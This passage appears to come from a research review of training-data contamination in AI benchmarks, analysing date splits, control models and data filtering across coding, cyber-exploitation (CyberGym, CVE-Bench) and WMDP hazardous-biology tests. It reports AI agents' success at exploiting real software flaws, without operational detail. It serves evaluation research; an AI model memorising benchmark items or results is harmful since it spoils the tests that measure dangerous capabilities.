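Memorisation alone doesn't easily explain some of the other results. When Roberts and colleagues gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title, the models were no better at recalling the titles of widely copied problems. The problems also changed after the cutoff. The median input in Codeforces' public test cases grew from 18 characters to 38, and the researchers suggest that longer inputs are harder. They acknowledge that some hidden factor could have affected both the models' exposure to the problems and their performance.

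Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a growing benchmark, *LiveCodeBench*. They collected 511 problems from contests held on three sites between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all from LeetCode and AtCoder, and recorded each contest's date. An evaluator can then test a new model only on problems from after the model's training cutoff. The score is the share of the model's programs that pass all of a problem's tests.

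Several models did much worse on newer LeetCode problems. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model scored about 60% on problems from May 2023 but about 0% on those from September, the month the model was released. GPT-4o's score dropped on problems from November 2023 onwards, around its training cutoff. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

Jain and colleagues made two comparisons that help rule out drift. On AtCoder, the same models' scores stayed fairly level over the months, so the models had not become worse at new problems in general. Several other models, including GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models, showed no drastic change on the same LeetCode problems. If LeetCode's problems had suddenly become much harder, those models should have done worse too.

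### Two models on the same tasks

The second comparison works for any benchmark if the evaluator can find a suitable control model. The simplest control has a cutoff earlier than all the tasks, so it can't have learned any of the solutions. Its gap shows only the drift. Subtracting that gap from the tested model's gap leaves the effect of contamination. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

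In the table below, the model under test has the same 15-point gap in both cases, and the control shows where it comes from.

| | Old tasks | New tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contamination alone** | | | |
| Model under test | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| Control | 35% | 35% | 0 points |
| Difference | | | 15 points |
| **Drift alone** | | | |
| Model under test | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Control | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
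| Difference | | | 0 points |

The control can be weaker than the model under test, as it is here, because the comparison uses only each model's change in score between the groups. But the comparison assumes that drift changes both models' scores by the same number of points.

A control model can also have a cutoff later than all the tasks. It may have learned solutions from both groups, but if it learned about the same share of each, the effect cancels out of the gap between its two scores. This is useful because models that predate every task are often too weak to be good controls.

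The ideal control would be a copy of the same model trained without the leaked items. Zhang and Stadie made such a pair by further training two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens of text, plus news-style documents about the subjects of forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The gap in squared forecasting error between questions from before and after the boundary was 0.053 for the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.001 for the clean copy.

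The comparison detected the planted leak but overstated the benefit. The average gain on the leaked questions was only 0.024. Much of the rest of the gap probably came from worse forecasts on the new questions. Since 83% of the leaked outcomes were "no", the contaminated copy had learned to lean towards "no", which made its forecasts worse on later questions where "yes" was more common. Contamination had lowered *b* in the gap formula as well as raising the score on old questions. This could also happen in a multiple-choice test if the leaked answers follow a pattern, but it seems less likely in a hacking test, where the model has to find a secret string.

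Without such a copy, evaluators have to use models that already exist. Zhang and Stadie did this with LiveCodeBench's published results. They compared GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on problems from the 160 days before and after a date, then subtracted the same difference for control models whose cutoffs were later than all the problems. They tried each model's cutoff and several other dates. The table shows the remaining difference at the two models' cutoffs.

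| Model | At October 2023 | At April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) | +9.0 points | −5.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (cutoff April 2024) | +1.7 points | +9.5 points |

Each model had a statistically significant gap only at its own cutoff. If the problems had become harder in October 2023, both models should have done worse from then on, so drift is a poor explanation. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o than for Claude. When the researchers separated the problems by difficulty, GPT-4o's gap remained significant at 8.9 points, while Claude's fell to 7.9 points with an interval that just included zero.

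The same analysis worked less well for newer models. GPT-5-Mini and Kimi-K2 had no gap at their cutoffs, and DeepSeek-V3 had significant gaps only at dates other than its cutoff. GPT-5's result was −11.9 points, which would mean that contamination had made it worse at old problems. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the method's main assumption failed because the control models had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems. An error of the same size in the other direction would have looked like strong evidence of contamination.

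Weak controls tend to cause this error. Suppose drift alone lowers the score of the model under test from 40% to 25%. A weak control that solves 5% of the old tasks can't fall by 15 points. If it solves 2% of the new tasks, its score falls by only 3 points, and the other 12 points of the tested model's drop look like contamination. When Zhang and Stadie used an early version of GPT-4, with a cutoff before all the LiveCodeBench problems, as the control for GPT-4o, they got estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 points. They did not trust these estimates because the two models' scores moved quite differently over time. A control that solves nearly every task has a similar problem, since it may still solve the newer tasks that are harder for the model under test.

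An evaluator can check a control model on tasks that are too new for either model to have learned. If drift affects both models equally, their scores on these tasks should rise and fall together. Using several controls also helps, because a result that depends on the choice of control is weak evidence.

A control removes some of the bias but none of the noise. In the 54-task example, suppose a control solves 10 of the 25 old tasks and 6 of the 15 new ones. Its gap is zero, so the estimated effect of contamination is still 20 points. But both gaps have a standard error of 16 points. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 23 points and a 95% interval from −24 to +64. The true interval is probably narrower, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. The evaluator can account for this by subtracting the control's result from the other model's on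 each task before averaging.

### How rewriting a question can hide the gap

Even without drift, the gap in scores depends on how the source material is turned into questions. The clearest example is *Test of Time*, where Zhang and colleagues found a drop after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions but not on multi-step ones.

For the multi-step questions, the researchers started with 20,277 papers from May 2023 to June 2025, and the model o4-mini wrote questions from 1,098 of them. Each question had a single correct answer that took at least five steps to reach. After a manual check, 1,643 questions remained. The researchers gave these to eight models from four developers. The models' training cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to January 2025.

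Scores improved by an average of 2.19 percentage points after the cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 3.78. All eight models improved in physics and six improved in mathematics, where Llama 3.3 fell by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results (eight models in two subjects) as independent, although the models answered the same questions. Zhang and colleagues can't explain the improvement, but suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones, which would make the newer questions easier. In the gap formula, *b* would then be larger than *a*.

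The table shows how much each model's score fell on the fill-in-the-blank questions.

| Model | Papers | Drop after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 400 papers from the new collection | 0.7 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | The same 400 papers | 1.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The same 400 papers | 2.3 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | An earlier collection | 3.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | The same earlier collection | 3.8 points |
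| Llama 3.1 405B | The same earlier collection | 5.3 points |

Each model's drop on the 400 papers is too small to mean much on its own. With five blanks per paper, each model gave 2,000 answers, and even if half came from each side of the cutoff, the standard error of the drop would be about 2 points. The result is more convincing because all six models show a drop.

Zhang and colleagues then had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the wording, variable names and test values but keeping the algorithm needed to solve each problem. Among the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer did clearly worse on those from after their cutoffs.

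This result also supports the view that the original gap came from contamination, although the researchers present it as a reason to distrust the gap as a sign of contamination. Rewriting kept the algorithms the same, so if the newer problems were harder to solve, they should have stayed harder. The gap should disappear only if it came from remembering the original text. In the formula, rewriting would have lowered *m* towards *a* and left *a* − *b* unchanged. Rewritten tasks may therefore give evaluators a fairer score, but they are a poor way to find out whether the originals leaked.

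Rewriting doesn't always remove the effect, as the *CleanScore* experiment with reworded science questions showed. Zhang and colleagues also got a mixed result with multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia. When they reworded the questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's drop after the cutoff shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, and GPT-4's drop of 1.0 turned into a rise of 2.8. GPT-4o-mini still dropped by 5.0 points, compared with 7.6 on the original questions. A model can probably recognise a memorised news event in new wording more easily than a disguised programming problem.

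Zhang and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's probability of giving an answer would change if one training document were given slightly more weight. They chose OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters and public training data, and 40 papers known to be in that data. For each paper, they wrote one question of each kind and ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on the answer.

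| | Fill-in-the-blank questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Source paper ranked first | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Source paper in the top three | 40 of 40 (100%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The model had trained on all 40 papers, but for most of the generated questions the source paper was not among the strongest influences on the answer. This fits the explanation that training on a paper helps a model little with a question that looks very different from it. But the sample is small, and influence functions are approximations. The experiment also used a much smaller model than the eight that answered the 1,643 questions, and source papers may influence a larger model's answers differently.

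### Why no gap does not mean no contamination

Zhang and colleagues say they do not take the absence of a drop as proof that a test is clean. The gap formula shows several ways a contaminated test can have no gap.

- The new tasks may be easier. With *c* = 0.3, *m* = 0.9, *a* = 0.40 and *b* = 0.55, the model solves 55% of both groups. The gap is zero, but the score on the old tasks is still 15 points too high.
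- The new tasks may have leaked as well, for example because post-training used newer data than the stated cutoff suggests. If the model learned 30% of the solutions in each group and there is no drift, it again scores 55% on both, and now both scores are 15 points too high.
- The leak may not have helped. If *m* = *a*, the model has seen the solutions but solves those tasks no more often than the others. The test is contaminated in the sense that its answers were in the training data, but the score is correct. This may be what happened with most of the generated questions in *Test of Time*.
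- There may be too few tasks to detect the gap.

The way an evaluator plots the results can also hide a gap. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 322 programming problems in which a program has to query a judge for hidden information, such as the contents of a list, using a limited number of queries. Most come from Codeforces, and the rest from AtCoder and two international student competitions.

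To look for contamination, Li and colleagues computed a model's average score on all problems from a chosen year or later, then moved the year forward and repeated the calculation. They did this for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. If a model had memorised problems up to a certain date, they expected its score to fall off a "cliff" when the starting year passed that date. All six curves changed gradually, which they took as a sign that no single sharp boundary in time explained the scores.

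However, this method smooths out the sudden drop it is meant to find, because each average includes all the later years. Suppose a benchmark has the same number of problems from each of eight years, and a model solves 60% of the problems in each of the first seven years but only 40% in the eighth, which comes after its cutoff. Its average is 57.5% from year 1 onwards, 56% from year 4, 53% from year 6, 50% from year 7 and 40% for year 8 alone. The 20-point drop looks like a gradual decline that steepens near the end. The sweep also used the same years for every model and did not compare scores on either side of each model's own cutoff.

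Plotting each year separately would show the whole drop between years 7 and 8. But with 40 problems a year, each point would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so even a real drop of 20 points could be hard to distinguish from chance.

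## Date splits in tests of cyber capability

Temporal splits suit cyber tests best because so much of the test material has a public date. Open-source projects keep dated patches, and many known vulnerabilities have a dated entry in the CVE catalogue. People keep disclosing new vulnerabilities, so evaluators can replace items that have become too old. At least three teams have compared a model's success rates on real vulnerabilities from before and after its training cutoff. None found a gap clearly larger than chance would produce, but they all had too few recent items to rule out a moderate one.

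### Reproducing, exploiting and finding a flaw

A cyber test can support three different claims about a model.

- It can reproduce a disclosed flaw. The model gets a description or a patch and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program.
- It can exploit a disclosed flaw. The model has to turn the flaw into actual harm, such as access to a protected file.
- It can find an undisclosed flaw. The model gets the program and no information about what is wrong with it.

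Only the claim that a model can find flaws requires that no solution was public. An attacker who targets organisations that are slow to patch can read the advisory and the patch, so a model that has read them has no unfair advantage in reproducing or exploiting the flaw. If the model has also read a finished exploit, its score is weaker evidence about flaws without one, but it could still give that exploit to an attacker. In a discovery test, a single earlier patch or write-up can spoil the item, because the model may remember the flaw instead of finding it.

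Discovery tests depend on label delay, the same lag in finding faults that spoils training labels in defect prediction. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran AI agents on open-source software, and the agents found nine previously unknown flaws that had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. A model trained during that time could have read the code but no text that marked it as faulty. Once a flaw is known, it is no longer useful for a discovery test.

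A date split can recreate the search for an undisclosed flaw by using one that became public after the model's training cutoff. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 code containing 142 such flaws, without describing them. It triggered the intended flaw in 5 cases (3.5%), the same rate as for flaws of all dates.

### What the date splits found

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), the oldest and smallest of the three studies, tested ten models on 15 flaws, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. A one-day vulnerability is one that is public but that the target system has not yet patched. When given a description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts, and the other nine models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one (7%), so the test supports a claim about exploiting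 known flaws but not about finding them.

GPT-4's cutoff was 6 November 2023. Four of the flaws were published before that date and 11 after it. GPT-4 exploited all 4 of the earlier flaws and 9 of the 11 later ones, a gap of 18 percentage points. That gap means very little with so few flaws, because both failures would fall among the later ones about 52% of the time even if the cutoff made no difference.

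The dates are also uncertain. Two of the later flaws have entries published in February and March 2024 but CVE numbers from 2023, so the projects may have published the patches before the cutoff. If both were moved to the earlier group, GPT-4 would have succeeded on 5 of 6 earlier flaws and 8 of 9 later ones, which reverses the gap. The agent could also search the web, which a training cutoff does not prevent.

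The success rate of 9 out of 11 on flaws published after the cutoff is more informative than the gap. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 95%, and even 52% would be substantial. How much of that success came from the model's own ability depends on what the agent found online.

CyberGym is about a hundred times larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 projects, disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. They come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source programs with random inputs. The main task is to reproduce a flaw from a short description and the unpatched code. The model succeeds if its input crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. Wang and colleagues split the flaws by disclosure date for the four models that had more than 50 flaws after the split date.

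In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel. They gave the models the patch for each flaw, blocked internet access and counted any kernel crash as success. They also checked by hand that the crashes came from the intended flaw, but only for the stronger model. Both models had a cutoff of 30 September 2024. Pu and colleagues dated each flaw by when its patch was submitted, not by its CVE entry.

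They also at least partly checked for difficulty drift. Flaws that depend on the exact timing of events, which were much harder for the models, made up 24% of each group. The main types of memory error were also about equally common in both.

The table shows the results of all three studies. The p-value, from Fisher's exact test, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the cutoff had no effect. Fang and colleagues did not report a p-value, but it can be calculated from their counts.

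| Study | Model | Solved before cutoff | Solved after cutoff | Gap in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | +18 | 1.00 |
| CyberGym | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | −0.6 | 0.87 |
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | +4.1 | 0.13 |
| CyberGym | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | −0.2 | 0.86 |
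| CyberGym | o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | −0.4 | 0.77 |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 22 of 42 (52.4%) | +6.2 | 0.55 |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex | 28 of 58 (48.3%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | +3.0 | 0.84 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had no strong effect on CyberGym, and the data support little more than that. The benchmark is large, but its groups of later flaws are small. The comparison for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included 88 later flaws, enough to reliably detect a gap of at least about 10 percentage points. Because Claude solved only 12% of the flaws, the test would probably have missed contamination unless leaks accounted for nearly all of the model's successes on old flaws. GPT-4.1 solved old flaws 1.7 times as often as new ones, which could be chance or a real effect.

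The low scores are better evidence than the p-values. A model's score on old items can't be lower than the part that comes from memorised solutions, *cm* in the gap formula. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve 90% of the flaws whose solutions it had learned, it had learned the solutions to at most about 13% of the old flaws (0.119/0.9).

For the stronger of Pu and colleagues' models, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −14 to +26 points. They also looked at successes on the first attempt, where memorised solutions should show up most clearly. The stronger model had 6 such successes, 3 of them on later flaws, and the weaker model had 10, also with 3 on later flaws. Later flaws made up 42% of the total, so these counts are roughly what one would expect without memorisation, though 16 cases are very few. The models were also given the patch, which left them less to gain from memory, so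 the result may not carry over to tests that withhold it.

### How quickly a dated set goes stale

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 critical flaws in web applications, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. It reports no split by cutoff, but the test was fully clean because every flaw was published after the October 2023 cutoff of GPT-4o, the model tested. Given five attempts and no description of the flaw, the best agents exploited 13% of the applications. With a description, they exploited 25% according to the results section, but 13% according to the introduction.

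Eleven months later, in February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the same 40 flaws, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). The original agents had scored 8% on a single attempt without a description. GPT-5.3-Codex has a cutoff of 31 August 2025, more than a year after the newest flaw. Better models and better agent software must explain much of the rise, but because all the flaws predate the cutoff, nobody can use them to separate those improvements from exposure to published solutions. Both scores also come from the benchmark's original version, and an audit later found problems with how that version judged success.

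CyberGym has aged in the same way. It has 142 flaws from after GPT-4.1's cutoff and 113 from after GPT-5's, but its newest flaw is from April 2025, so it has none from after the cutoff of any model with an August 2025 cutoff.

Even a benchmark released in 2026 may have almost no clean items. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) introduced a test based on 40 flaws in Linux and Windows. Only one flaw was newer than the cutoffs of five models, and three were newer than those of two others. The researchers reported these counts and declined to compute a success rate. Their combinations of model and agent software produced 16 results on flaws newer than the model's cutoff, but these covered only three distinct flaws, and 13 of the 16 were on Windows tasks. A pooled rate would have counted the same flaws repeatedly and mixed the effect of recency with that of platform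 difficulty.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much remembering a public solution could help. When the researchers supplied a public input that triggers the flaw, the success rate rose from 7.5% to 22.8%. A model that remembered the trigger might improve about as much, although most attempts failed even when the input was supplied.

Some benchmarks that contain many real software flaws don't report scores split by date. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 344 flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. GPT-5.5 solved 58% of them, but the paper doesn't give separate scores for flaws from before and after the model's cutoff. OpenAI has since used the benchmark to test newer models.

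When few or no later items are left, evaluators can look directly for signs of memorisation. *CheckerBench* (2026) has 300 tasks in which a model writes a program that detects a known flaw, and only three of the flaws became public after the release of Claude Opus 4.8. On 100 of the tasks, the researchers reworded the text, then also renamed the functions and variables. The renaming cut the share of flaws that Claude could identify by CVE number from 10% to 1%, but its success rate fell by only 3 points. Recognising a flaw therefore seems to have helped it little, at least on this defensive task.

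BOTS v1, an older public test, gave a much less reassuring result. In this test, the model answers questions about a security incident by searching through computer logs. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), researchers withheld the logs and every other tool. GPT-5.6 Sol still earned 50.5% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, while Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. Guessing can't easily explain such a large difference between strong models, though some answers may be guessable from the questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family as Sol, earned only 13.1%. Evaluators therefore can't assume that recent models remember an old test equally well.

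The obvious remedy is to keep adding new flaws to the benchmark. Lee and colleagues built an automated pipeline that turns a newly disclosed flaw into a task if it has a patch and an input that triggers it. CyberGym's newest 139 flaws span almost nine months, or about 16 a month. At that rate, a test run one year after a model's cutoff would include about 190 flaws from after the cutoff, more than any of the published comparisons had.

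Someone must also sort the flaws again for each model. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting flaws in Java code, includes a program that divides the test set into a "risky" group from before the model's cutoff and a "clean" group from after it. The developers expect users to report the score on the clean group next to the overall score. The program sorts flaws by the publication dates of their CVE entries, so it can put a flaw in the wrong group if a patch was public earlier.

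### New tasks and undisclosed flaws

An evaluator can avoid the problem of dates by writing new tasks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes 50 challenges that were developed with outside organisations and not based on public ones. They cover several phases of an attack, including gathering information and avoiding detection, which lists of software flaws leave out. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50, including 8 of the 10 easiest but none of the 12 hardest.

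If the tasks stay secret, no model has trained on them, so the evaluator does not need to know any model's training cutoff. The score is then useful without a comparison to older tasks. But new tasks can still resemble old ones, and once someone publishes the new tasks, later models can train on them. Outsiders also can't check secret tasks, which matters when a developer tests its own model.

New tasks also take many hours of expert work. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs for a reverse-engineering test, or about 260 hours per program. By comparison, Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours to set up and reproduce each existing flaw. The 19 programs yielded 1,572 scored tasks, though tasks about the same program are not independent.

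Real systems with undisclosed flaws come closest to a direct test of discovery. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* (2026) tests models on current phones, databases and other real systems. The model gets a goal, such as reading a protected file, but no hint about where a weakness might be. As in Cybench, a hidden flag proves that it reached the goal. No public solution exists when the evaluator sets the challenge, so the model cannot have memorised one. Some challenges instead use older versions with known flaws, and Irregular labels these separately because they measure exploitation.

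This design makes failures hard to interpret because, unlike in a test built on a known flaw, the evaluator can't be sure that a solution exists. When a model fails, it may have missed a weakness, or the phone may have no weakness that leads to the goal. Irregular estimates the difficulty of each challenge in advance, corrects the estimate after seeing what models achieve, and draws conclusions only from the whole set of challenges. It also gives credit for partial progress.

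When a model finds a flaw, Irregular reports it to the manufacturer. Once the flaw is public, the same target tests only whether a model can exploit something known. The company therefore compares models only on the same fixed version of the benchmark and at the same time. It does not treat a run in June and a run in September as comparable, even if the target has not changed.

Irregular sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the view that public benchmarks are no longer good enough. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, published by Irregular, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic use the company's evaluations. Irregular's announcement of FrontierCyber reports that models solved some challenges and found new flaws, but it gives no success rates, so the results cannot yet be compared with those from CyberGym or CVE-Bench.

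### Scores near the ceiling

Independent evidence suggests that scores on older benchmarks are nearing their maximum. The best result in Wang and colleagues' tests on CyberGym was 22%. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 83.6% on CyberGym and 93% on CVE-Bench, according to a survey of published scores in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The argument that low scores leave little room for memorised solutions no longer applies to a model with scores this high.

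High scores also shrink the gap that contamination produces, as the gap formula shows. If a model solves 84% of the flaws whose solutions it hasn't learned, whatever their date, and always solves the 30% of old flaws whose solutions it has learned, its gap is only about 5 points. An evaluator would need roughly 800 flaws in each group to detect that gap reliably. At 16 new flaws a month, collecting the later group would take about four years, and the model would be long out of date by then.

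The score on later flaws can be useful even when the gap is not. If a model without web access reproduces 126 of 150 flaws that became public after its cutoff, it can do this kind of work without remembered solutions, whatever it scores on the old ones. That may be all an evaluator needs to know about reproducing flaws to make a decision about safeguards. However, the evaluator can't use the score to tell which of two very strong models is more capable, or how either would do on harder work.

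Some harder cyber benchmarks are not yet saturated. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models 898 real flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and asked for working exploits. The best model in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded on 157 (17%) within two hours per task. By August, the best published scores were 25% with a two-hour limit and 35% with six hours. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, therefore overgeneralized when he told Axios that his company had judged public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025.

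A test can also be too hard for a date split to work. Irregular described a set of realistic attack scenarios that no model had solved, and a model that scores zero on both old and new tasks has no gap to measure. A date split works best when models solve a moderate share of the items. CyberGym went from mostly unsolved to mostly solved in about a year, so evaluators have to collect recent flaws while scores are still in that range.

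## Biology and chemistry tests without usable dates

Most biology questions have no usable date for their answers because question writers seldom recorded their sources. Evaluators of biological and chemical capabilities therefore need other ways to check for contamination.

### The age of a question and the age of its answer

WMDP's multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge all became public at the same time, in March 2024. For any model, they are either all older than the cutoff or all newer, so an evaluator can't calculate a post-cutoff gap.

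An evaluator could instead try to date each question by its source. Li and colleagues wrote the biology questions from papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that Li and colleagues did not publish which question came from which paper. Even if they had, the paper's date would be only the latest possible date for each fact, because the fact may have appeared in an earlier review or lecture.

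The question and the fact can fall on different sides of a model's cutoff.

| Question became public | Fact became public | What the model could have read in training |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | Before the cutoff | The question, its answer and the literature |
| After the cutoff | Before the cutoff | The literature only |
| After the cutoff | After the cutoff | Neither |

Questions about facts newer than a model's training cutoff suit a test of discovery, but they are nearly useless for testing what the model knows. A model without web access can't have learned those facts, so it would do badly even if its score on older facts was valid.

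New questions about old facts are much more informative, because a model that answers them has the knowledge and can't have memorised the questions. The age of a fact hardly affects the danger, since an attacker can use a method from 1995 as well as one from 2025. Its age matters only if someone claims that the model has more than knowledge, for example that it can solve laboratory problems nobody has described.

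A developer could therefore check WMDP by having experts write new questions to the same specification. The new questions would have to be as hard as the old ones. If a model scores about 85% on the 1,273 old biology questions, roughly 580 new ones would be enough to reliably detect a 5-point gap. WMDP cost over $200,000, or at least $55 per published question, so the new set might cost upwards of $30,000, which is not much for a company that trains frontier models.

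### How developers report WMDP scores

Three recent reports use WMDP as evidence about a model's danger. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Amazon's most capable model at the time. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) covers a model for writing and reasoning about code. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers that company's first open-weight model.

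| Report | Biology | Chemistry | Treatment of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | 84% | 66% | Kept verbatim WMDP questions out of a separate expert exercise |
| Meta | 78.1% | 64.6% | None alongside the WMDP scores |
| Reflection | – | 62.4% | Searched the training data for "designated" tests, without naming WMDP |

For Amazon's expert exercise, specialists from Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, chose 120 prompts and left out any that appeared word for word in WMDP. This precaution protected the exercise but not the WMDP score. Nova Premier answered 78 of the prompts directly, and the experts rated those answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. This is useful evidence that the model's knowledge extends beyond WMDP's own questions, although the prompts could still include close paraphrases of them.

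Krishna and colleagues also call Nova Premier's gains over its predecessor, 2 points in biology and 3 in chemistry, "modest but reliable". If the scores are independent, the standard errors of those differences are about 1.5 and 3.3 points, so chance could easily explain either gain. Contamination could also explain them, since a model that had memorised a fifth of the biology questions and answered 80% of the others correctly would score 84%, four points above its real level.

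Meta and Reflection mainly compare their models with other open-weight models. Meta found that Code World Model scored 8 points below Llama 4 Maverick in biology and concluded from this and other tests that releasing it would add little risk. Such a comparison is fair only if the models have had similar exposure to the test. If Llama had seen more of the questions, Code World Model would look safer than it is. The difference may equally come from Code World Model's specialisation in programming, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

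### Removing the knowledge from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* comes closest to a controlled experiment on what a WMDP score depends on. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch with and without text about hazardous biology.

1. They started with papers that the WMDP team had collected, including those behind the benchmark's questions. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers, and after further selection 6,178 terms remained.
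2. They flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms.
3. For the strong filter, they removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program examined the flagged documents and removed only about 5% of the total.
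4. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models therefore had as much training text as the unfiltered one, a control that Tan and colleagues' comparison of defect predictors lacked.

| WMDP biology questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 that other models could answer from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
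| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 asked without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

Filtering lowered the overall score by 12 to 13 points. The average on four general tests barely changed with the strong filter and rose slightly with the weak one. A good part of the unfiltered model's score therefore came from training on text about the subject, as it should in a test of knowledge.

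The experiment can't show how much of the WMDP score came from memorised questions. A web page with WMDP questions on it would also contain many of the listed terms, so the filter would remove the questions along with the literature. Separating the two effects would require training two models on the same literature, with the benchmark's questions added to the training data of only one.

The filtered models still scored 40%, but a model can score well above the 25% expected from blind guessing with very little knowledge of biology, since always picking the longest option gives 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues hid the options and measured the probability the models assigned to each answer separately, the filtered models dropped to about 25%. This format is harder, so they may still have known a little.

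To find the questions with shortcuts, the researchers showed three other models only each question's four answer options. These models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 questions. If they had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on about 20.

A model that had memorised the benchmark could also pass this test without using a shortcut. O'Brien and colleagues therefore included Llama 3.3, whose stated cutoff of December 2023 is before WMDP's release. It did best of the three, which is good evidence that most of the 405 questions can be answered without having seen them. However, the check relies on the stated cutoff, and newer post-training data could undermine it.

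These questions may require more knowledge than the term "shortcuts" suggests. Strong filtering lowered accuracy on them by 24 points, compared with 9 on the others. Some probably have only one option that makes biological sense, which a model trained on text about the field can identify.

The researchers also checked whether the filtered models did worse only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 documents containing such questions, minus any that the filter caught. Both models improved by about 2 points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

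These models were small and far behind the best of their time. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology, in which case filtering would lower its score less.

### Searching the training data

A developer can search its own training data for the test questions. The usual method is to cut each text into overlapping runs of tokens, called n-grams, and count how many a test question shares with a training document. Reflection used runs of 13 tokens and removed any document that contained at least 30% of the distinct runs in a test item.

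A question of 40 tokens has 28 such runs, and a verbatim copy contains all of them. If someone replaces the 14th token, 15 runs survive (54%) and the search still finds the copy. If they also replace the 27th, only two survive (7%) and the search misses it. The search is good at finding copies, but it can miss a light paraphrase and will almost certainly miss a paper that states the same fact in its own words.

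Reflection used a more thorough method for its competitive-programming data. It compared texts by meaning as well as wording and had a language model judge whether a training solution would solve a test problem after only mechanical changes. A similar method could work for biology questions, but the developer would have to decide when a paper is too close to a question, because removing every paper that contains an answer would remove the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

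A search also helps only with the tests that the developer includes in it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a model that screens prompts for attacks. While assembling its training data, the developers checked for overlap with only four internal test sets. They later scanned 736,803 training texts for the public tests and found overlap with 27.1% of a Russian test. They had used the repository behind that test as a training source. They acknowledge that their scan can't detect translated or disguised copies.

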